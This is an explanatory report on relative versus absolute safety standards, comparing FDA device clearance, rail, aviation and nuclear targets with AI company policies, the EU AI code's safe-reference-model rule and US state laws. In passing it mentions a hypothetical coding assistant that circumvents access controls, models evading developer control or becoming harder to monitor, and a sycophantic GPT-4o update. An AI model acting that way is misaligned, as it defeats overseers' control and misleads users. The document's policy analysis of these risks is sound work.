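Critics also object to what the new policy permits. The old exception applied when a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to cross thresholds first, even if the added risk isn't small, and fears that pointing to competitors will become an almost universal excuse. In response to the charge that Anthropic is starting a race to the bottom, Karnofsky argues that promises to pause unilaterally were doing little good, and that abandoning them at the last moment would have sent a worse signal than a principled revision.

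Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to go on making a promise it wouldn't keep, and they note that it hasn't lowered any existing safeguards. They also value its new Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and cover some models used only inside the company. But they doubt that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as a pause, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more transparent.

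The new policy reduces the incentive to understate a model's absolute risk, but it leaves an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous competitors are, since a comparison with them can help justify going ahead. Anthropic has some safeguards against this. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such a comparison, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how that affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is mandatory only if the trust requests it or if a report on highly capable models has significant redactions.

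### Checking the claim that "others already do this"

An outsider should first ask how risky the company thinks its own model is, regardless of competitors' models. A company that only compares its model with competitors' may be avoiding that question. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk.

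The company should also name the other model and its version, and show results from the same tests on both. If it knows about the competitor's safeguards only from a press release, it hasn't confirmed that they are weaker. For misuse, it needs evidence that the people likely to cause harm would use the other model. For accidents, the number of users the company would expose matters far more than what a competitor does.

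Other useful questions are how much total risk has risen since a fixed date, how many other companies have made the same argument, and what would make this company restore its safeguards. If the last question has no answer, a temporary exception can become the new standard.

Even a policy that sounds absolute may depend on competitors. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds enough safeguards. An outsider would need to know whether a competitor's release can change what OpenAI considers acceptable.

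## Relative and absolute standards in medicine, transport and nuclear power

Concern for competitors also shaped one of the best-known relative standards in law. When the US Congress began to regulate medical devices in 1976, it let manufacturers sell new devices that were equivalent to ones already on the market. One reason was to stop the makers of older devices from having a monopoly while their rivals waited for a full review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still clears most devices this way, so researchers can examine fifty years of results.

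### Equivalence to devices that nobody had reviewed

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divide devices into three classes by risk. For class III, the riskiest, Congress set an absolute standard called premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. But Congress realized that it couldn't take every existing pacemaker off the market while the FDA reviewed them. Devices sold before May 28, 1976 could therefore stay on sale without review until the FDA called for one. New devices could join them on the market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law.

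In this route, the manufacturer names an earlier device, the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the new one is "substantially equivalent". The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test:

1. The two devices must have the same intended use.
2. If they also have the same technological characteristics, they are equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

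A device that passes can serve as a predicate for others. The test gives a relative guarantee that the new device's risk is no higher than the predicate's, R(new) ≤ R(predicate), but it sets no absolute limit on the predicate's risk.

The 510(k) route was meant for exceptions, but it became the usual one. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) review. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 class III devices introduced since 1976 had reached the market as equivalents of existing devices.

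The case concerned Lora Lohr, whose pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defective lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic had obtained 510(k) clearance for the lead in 1982, and argued that the clearance amounted to a federal design requirement that overrode her claims under state law. The Supreme Court disagreed, adopting the lower court's description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". It noted that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety under the 1976 law, and that the FDA had warned Medtronic in its clearance letter against presenting clearance as official approval. Lohr could sue over the design because passing a comparison had not established that the lead was safe.

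At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, later reviewed the 510(k) route. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that nobody had systematically assessed the safety of the individual pre-1976 devices from which all predicates descend. Expert panels had considered only the risks of each type of device, in order to classify it. The committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a safety review while its standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and recommended replacing it.

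The FDA also seldom rejected a device on the basis of this comparison. About 15% of the class II and III submissions it decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of these equivalent. This high pass rate doesn't prove that the test was lax, because manufacturers may submit only good candidates. The committee found no public-health crisis and thought that long clinical use gave at least some confidence in the old devices, but it complained that the available data could not support a confident conclusion either way.

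### The ancestry of a metal hip

In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The earliest included three metal hips from before 1976. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes their finding in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

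In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL hip implant had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. About 93,000 patients had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

Two faults in the comparison contributed. The first was that the discontinued hips could still serve as the baseline for new ones. The FDA may not accept a predicate that it has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but a manufacturer's voluntary withdrawal doesn't disqualify a device. The second was what Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". The ASR XL resembled earlier devices in its surface, metal joint and head size, but no earlier device had combined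 all three. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its sycophantic GPT-4o update when it relied on the good results of changes it had tested separately.

A long chain also lets designs drift, as in the biocreep of drug trials. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports that loose readings of "intended use" have let significantly altered and even novel devices pass as equivalents. A chain can also start with almost no evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants and found no public clinical data for any of them. Two predated the law, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the other three had summaries that claimed some laboratory testing without giving details.

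### The defense of the route

Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, argues that equivalence is the right approach for most devices, and says that 98% of devices requiring review are reviewed this way. The argument is strongest for a small change to a well-understood product. Years of hospital use may reveal more about an infusion pump than a short trial of a nearly identical one could.

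Defenders also dispute the phrase from *Lohr*. The law firm Butler Snow contends that it misdescribes the process, and *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the case concerned a temporary early version of the process that has since been replaced. These objections have some merit, because since 1990 the FDA has had the power to demand clinical evidence where a new technology might make a device less safe than its predicate. But that evidence is still used to compare the device with its predicate, and the Institute of Medicine reached its conclusion two decades after the change.

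Both supporters and critics of the 510(k) route, which clears devices by comparison, have cited recall figures. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval, which requires a full review, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This doesn't show that comparison protects patients better than a full review, because the FDA sends the most dangerous kinds of device to full review. The fact that 97% of recalled devices had 510(k) clearance doesn't count against the route either, since nearly all devices have that clearance.

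A better test is to compare 510(k) devices with one another. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious category. Devices whose predicates had such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one as matched devices without a recalled predicate (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). An expert quoted by RAPS (2023) objected that a recall can result from unforeseen events or later changes, and that nobody can know in advance that a predicate will be recalled. That is fair for recalls that came afterward, but the study found that many of the predicates already had a history of Class I recalls, which a manufacturer or reviewer could have looked up. The figure is good evidence that a baseline's record predicts its successors' failures, but it doesn't measure how much harm better predicates would prevent, because the matching may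 not have removed every difference between the two groups.

### The FDA's repairs

The FDA's most direct response to the hip failures came in 2016, when it stopped relying on the comparison and required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. Congress had created that standard for high-risk devices forty years earlier. More than 500,000 Americans had already received metal-on-metal hips, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012).

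In 2018, the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers of devices that stay in the 510(k) route to rely on newer predicates or on objective performance criteria. Under these criteria, a manufacturer can show that a simple, well-understood device meets fixed test levels instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. This makes part of a relative standard absolute, although the FDA chooses the levels to match devices it already accepts.

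The agency also considered publicizing devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, but decided that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have decades of reassuring records, while old software may lack modern security. Its 2023 draft guidance instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- continues to perform safely in use
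- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use
- has never had a design-related recall.

If no such predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new device avoids the old one's faults. These are sensible rules for any relative guarantee, but they are recommendations and don't change the legal test.

AI devices need a different fix because their manufacturers update them so often. In 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, which the FDA had first proposed for AI in 2019. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change can still require one, for instance if it goes beyond the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

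The 2022 law also prevents a series of small updates from lowering the standard for the next product. If a device with a change plan serves as a predicate, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally reviewed, before any changes made under the plan.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Performance criteria | In use for selected device types since 2019 |
| Guidance on choosing predicates | Still a draft in early 2026; "Under Construction" in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* |
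| Change plans for AI devices | Final guidance in August 2025 |
| Change plans for all devices | Draft in 2024; the FDA planned to finalize it in fiscal 2026 |
| Lifecycle guidance for AI devices | Draft in January 2025; a top priority to finalize in fiscal 2027 |
| Guidance on generative AI devices | Discussion paper in August 2026; draft planned for fiscal 2027 |

The last two entries in the table come from Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, and from the FDA (2026), which has asked the public how it should assess and monitor generative AI devices. The entry on bad baselines is the least settled.

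### Reference systems on the railways

French rail law uses the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). A new rail or metro system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service.

"Globally" means that a lower risk in one place can offset a higher risk elsewhere. Suppose an existing metro line causes 10 serious injuries per 100 million journeys, 6 in collisions and 4 at the doors. A new driverless line that causes 2 in collisions and 7 at the doors passes because its total is 9, even though its doors are much more dangerous. GAMAB therefore limits the average risk but, unlike a slice-wise test, does not prevent individual risks from increasing.

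The European Union's common safety method for railways, Regulation 402/2013, offers three ways to show that a hazard is acceptable: following a recognized code of practice, comparing the system with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The conditions on a reference system are stricter than those on a 510(k) predicate. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today, and its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. If the new system differs from the reference, its developer has to show that it is at least as safe.

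Requiring the reference to still qualify for approval would have excluded the three discontinued hip implants. It also adds the absolute bound that a relative guarantee needs, because a regulator has to judge the reference acceptable by current standards.

Railway engineers in Germany developed a fixed limit called minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15 in developed countries, which the method sets at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system should not add noticeably to this. Since a person may be exposed to around 20 such systems, each may add at most a twentieth of it:

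2 in 10,000 × 5% = 1 in 100,000 deaths per person per year

MEM's limit doesn't depend on any existing railway. If an old line exposes its regular passengers to a risk of 3 in 100,000, a new line at 2 in 100,000 passes GAMAB and fails MEM. If the old line's risk is 1 in 10 million, a new line at 1 in a million fails GAMAB and passes MEM easily. GAMAB therefore gives more protection in a country whose railways are already very safe, and MEM gives more in one whose railways are dangerous. But engineers also based MEM's limit on a comparison with childhood deaths, along with a rough guess about how many systems people use. Death rates at those ages have since fallen, so repeating the calculation today would give a stricter limit.

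### Which human driver?

The UK and Germany both compare automated vehicles with human drivers, but they use different baselines. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes the test for careless driving in British law, so it describes how people ought to drive, not how they drive on average. In Germany, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving overall, which it called a positive balance of risks.

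Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reported in 2026 that its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. If the human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars have 18. There is no agreed crash rate for a careful and competent driver, so the last three rows below are hypothetical.

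| Human comparison | Injury crashes over the same distance | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's comparable drivers | 100 | 82% fewer |
| Careful driver with half that rate | 50 | 64% fewer |
| Careful driver with a quarter of it | 25 | 28% fewer |
| Careful driver with a tenth of it | 10 | 80% more |

Drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the average human crash rate, so a driverless car can beat that average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Suppose that over the same distance average drivers have 100 crashes, careful drivers have 25 and a new driverless car has 40. A regulator that required the car to match careful drivers would keep it off the road, although replacing average drivers with it would prevent 60 of every 100 crashes. A regulator that required it only to beat the average would approve it, but careful drivers who switched to it would have 60% more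 crashes.

The UK law addresses both concerns because its principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles, which is close to the German test.

Waymo's figure covers injuries and can't be used to compare death rates. In the United States, road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 270 million miles would bring only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. City streets also differ from the high-speed roads where many fatal crashes happen.

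### A limit of zero

The strictest absolute standard in US safety law is the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. It prohibits any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and whatever the additive's benefits.

The clause became harder to apply as science improved. Chemists learned to detect smaller traces, and more animal tests turned up more carcinogens, so additives became illegal without becoming more dangerous. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because of tumors in rats, Congress stopped it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumors arose in a way that didn't apply to people. In the 1980s, the FDA tried to exempt trivial risks so that it could permit two cosmetic dyes under a similar clause for colorings. One had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in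 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not allowed such an exception.

For pesticides, the Delaney clause could increase risk. The National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. Regulators applied the zero limit to new pesticides while older ones stayed in use, so a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could not replace an old one with a larger risk. A relative standard would have allowed the replacement. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

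The clause still binds the FDA on food additives. In January 2025, the agency withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, while explaining that the mechanism does not occur in humans. The standard is easy to enforce, but it no longer separates serious dangers from negligible ones.

### Failure targets in aviation

Aviation regulators set limits above zero. In the US and Europe, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. European guidance explains where this number came from:

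1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 1 per 10 million hours.
3. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this.
4. An airliner was assumed to have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion.

Engineers apply the limit as an absolute standard, but they derived it from a relative one. They took a baseline with a known record, expressed that record as a fixed number, and divided the number among the parts of the aircraft.

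No test could confirm such a rate directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the use of backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if even 1% of failures disable both at once, the combined rate is about one in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. For software, regulators require more rigorous development and testing of the functions whose failure would do more damage, but they don't ask for a probability.

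The Boeing 737 MAX showed how such a target can fail. Boeing classified an unintended activation of its automatic flight control system MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. The limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times looser than the limit of 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had never applied the stricter limit to that failure, so the limit itself was not at fault. A relative rule also played a part, because Boeing had certified the MAX as a modification of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which allowed some parts of the design to follow older requirements.

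### Nuclear goals as a share of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mixed the two kinds of standard openly. In its safety goals of 1986, it decided that nuclear plants should not add significantly to the risks people already face, and defined "significantly" as a tenth of one percent:

- For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents.
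- For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If the everyday risks are about 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 a year, the limits are 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The commission's staff keep these numbers fixed because recalculating the limit every year would have allowed reactors to become more dangerous as overdose deaths rose. In 2022, the US rate of accidental deaths was about 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses.

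A second, qualitative goal is that the risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by other viable means. This resembles the competitor clauses of AI companies, but the commission applies it alongside the fixed limits, not as a reason to relax them.

Nobody can measure whether a plant meets a limit of 5 in 10 million, so engineers estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage the core. They also use simpler targets, such as less than 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 95 reactors in the US, meeting that target exactly would mean about one such accident a century on average. The operating record can therefore reveal a large error in the calculations, but it can't confirm that they are right.

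### What the better standards had in common

Comparison worked best where someone counted failures in both the new system and the old one. The Australian joint registry did this for hip implants. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, its data showed after nine months that the ASR had a high rate of repeat surgery compared with conventional hips. The FDA's comparison had relied on similarity of design, which gave little indication of how the implant would wear inside a patient. For a coding assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to approve a successor because it has the same architecture and training method as its predecessor, without comparing how often the two destroy files.

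When harm is too rare for regulators to count failures, aviation and nuclear regulators rely on calculated limits, which depend on detailed knowledge of how components fail and whether they fail together. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how a language model comes to take a catastrophic action. They can adopt a limit such as 1 in a billion much more easily than they can do the engineering needed to show that a model meets it.

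Regulators that approve products by comparison also need a way to retire a baseline that turns out to be unsafe. European rail law does this by requiring that the reference system still qualify for approval. Under 510(k), the FDA has to act against a predicate or go to court to disqualify it, so a bad product that its manufacturer quietly withdraws remains available as a baseline. A regulator that lets developers compare a new AI model with an approved one could avoid this by disqualifying the old model as a baseline whenever its developer withdraws it for safety reasons, and by rechecking every later model whose approval depended on it.

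## AI rules that compare a model with an approved one

European Union rules for the most capable AI models allow a comparison much like the one in the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Developers can meet the extra duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025.

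The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with an absolute standard. A developer may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria the developer writes and justifies. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 adds a relative standard, which lets a developer skip some of the work for any of these risks if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

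### What can serve as a reference

A model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
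3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A relative guarantee needs a bound on the baseline, and for newer reference models the full assessment supplies it. But the developer judges whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office must have received the report but need not have approved it.

Older references may have no such bound, because a model on sale on July 9, 2025 can qualify even if it has never had the full assessment, just as devices sold before 1976 could become predicates under 510(k). When the code came out, the experts who led the chapter's drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it covered. This exception matters less as time passes, because a new model can use an old reference only if the new model is no more capable. Developers of models released before August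 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. However, Appendix 2 sets no date after which an unassessed model stops being a valid reference.

This rule is much narrower than the competitor clauses in company policies because it requires a developer to know the reference model well. A developer could hardly know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as the reference.

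### What makes a model "similarly safe or safer"

The new model also has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could bring about the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
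3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information. This margin makes the test stricter, whereas the margin in a non-inferiority test lets a new model be slightly worse. Suppose the reference model and a new model each answer 400 questions about cyberattacks, and the reference gets 40% right while the new model gets 39%. If the results are independent, the 95% upper limit on the new model's true score is about 4.7 percentage points above the reference's, so the new model could well be more capable. If the new model had scored 29%, the upper limit would be about 5.5 points below the reference's. The code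 gives no figure for the safety margin or for a "minor" gain, so developers must choose both.

### What the status changes

A model with this status is exempt from several duties that involve outsiders:

- The developer doesn't need independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
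- It doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models. This exemption requires the model to qualify for every systemic risk the developer has identified.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify how the reference model and the new model meet each condition.

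If a reference model loses its status, the code gives the developer six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. This is stricter than 510(k), but six months is a long time if the reference model has turned out to be dangerous. The developer can act sooner, and if the newer model's own risks become unacceptable, it must address them directly, withdrawing the model if necessary.

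The code is less clear about whether a model that used the shortcut can serve as the reference for the next one. A reference model released after the code must have completed a full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably has not. If the AI Office reads the text that way, no chain of comparisons can form. On a looser reading, each model could add another "minor" gain in ability, and the baseline would drift.

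The code also compares models for security. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if that model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, even if the downloadable model is unsafe. Another company's open release can therefore end a developer's duty to protect its model. The reasoning is the same as in Google DeepMind's security exception.

### A distilled model and a stronger successor

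Suppose the developer of the coding assistant has fully assessed it and found its risks acceptable. The developer now wants to release two more models through its own service. One is a smaller, cheaper model distilled from the assistant, meaning that it learned by imitating the assistant's answers. The other is a more capable successor. These are the invented results for cyberattack risk:

| Measure | Reference | Distilled model | Successor |
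|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 61% | 78% |
| Cyberattack tasks solved | 40% | 29% | 57% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% | 99.5% |
| New way to cause harm | – | None foreseen | Can break into well-defended networks unaided |
| Similarly safe or safer? | – | Yes | No |

The distilled model passes because it scores lower on both benchmarks and refuses as many harmful requests, and because the developer knows of nothing else that would raise the risk. The successor fails because it is more able and adds a new way to cause harm, even though it refuses more harmful requests. It would probably fail for biological weapons too, whatever its score on biology, because the comparison for every risk includes general ability, where a gain of 8 points is hard to call minor. The developer can still release the successor, but only after a full assessment with outside evaluators.

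The shortcut therefore rarely helps with the releases that developers most often describe as safer than their predecessors. A flagship model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, so it won't qualify even if it has a better record of behavior.

The distilled model could also lose its status because of how the developer releases it. If anyone could download the weights, criminals could train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring. That would be a new way to cause harm if the reference model was available only through the developer's service.

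A harder case is a model that has lower benchmark scores but is more inclined to misbehave. Suppose the reference, like the old assistant in the earlier example, tries to get around an access control 10 times per 10,000 tasks and succeeds once. The distilled model tries 50 times and succeeds one time in twenty, so it causes 2.5 breaches per 10,000 tasks. It still passes the benchmark condition easily, because those benchmarks measure only ability. It also does nothing of a new kind, so it would fail only if the developer knew, or had reasonable grounds to suspect, that it tried more often.

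The result depends on how hard the developer looked for differences. The code lists tendencies among the things evaluations can assess, but it doesn't specify a benchmark for them in this comparison. A developer that never counts attempts will know of no difference, whereas a non-inferiority test would require the developer to count them. The AI Office could get much of the same protection by requiring a direct comparison of attempts on identical tasks before accepting that there is "no known difference".

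### Use since enforcement began

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

No developer appears to have announced that it relies on Appendix 2, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have published a decision or guidance on it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed interpretation of a different part of the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

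A developer could have relied on the provision several times even if no use has been made public. The status removes the duty to publish a summary of the report on the model, and the full justification goes only to the AI Office, which has to keep commercial information confidential.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing to a worked example. A company that adopted its wording could use "lighter-touch" evaluations to confirm that a similarly safe model stays within established limits. It would still do full assessments for any risk where the model didn't qualify as similarly safe, and watch for unexpected abilities. The code lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but it gives them no general exemption from doing their own evaluations, so a company would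 have to justify how light its evaluations were.

The AI Office has begun collecting information that could affect these comparisons. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and how they changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A serious incident could give reasonable grounds to believe that a reference model's risks are unacceptable, which would start the six-month period for every model that relies on it.

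### When modifying a model creates a new provider

The EU compares amounts of computation to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible as its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

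Freshfields explains that the one-third figure is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The limit is normally relative to the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

The computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of added danger. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior, and such fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training computation. The amount a company can use without becoming a provider also grows with the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could use up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the AI Act presumes systemic risk in a new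 model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

If a modifier exceeds the limit on a model with systemic risk, the new model is also presumed to have systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the corresponding safety duties, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The one-third limit doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later work counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the code, that developer must instead update its report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

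### Harm thresholds in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

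These numbers are absolute thresholds for how severe an incident must be. The law sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so it doesn't require an absolute guarantee. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out, which is a cautious way to apply an absolute standard.

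SB 53 also contains two comparisons. Under the first, risk from information that a model provides doesn't count if people can find substantially similar information in public sources other than AI foundation models, such as library books. This pre-AI baseline keeps a careless competitor from lowering the standard, because instructions available only from its chatbot don't excuse another model. The second comparison is between versions of a model, since a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law gives no numerical test for this and requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

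New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger absolute rule. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and from 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

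| Rule | Absolute part | Relative part | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 2 | Newer references must have acceptable risk | New model compared with the reference | Mixed |
| EU modification test | Fixed limit if the original's computation is unknown | A third of the original's computation | Mixed |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and damage | Non-AI sources; earlier version of the model | Mixed |
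| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Mixed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar harm threshold | Probably similar to California's | Probably mixed |

The Illinois entry is the least certain and is worth checking against the statute's definitions before a developer relies on it. In all three states, resembling an approved model doesn't excuse a model from a safety test, because the main duties are to publish, report and follow a framework. Comparing a model with its previous version only helps decide whether the developer must publish a new report.

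### What a regulator gains and risks

A regulator that accepts comparisons with an approved model can spend the effort it saves on models with new abilities. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a single risk. Evaluators would often learn little from spending that long on a distilled model that is weaker at everything.

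Comparisons within one company can also be more reliable than comparisons between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

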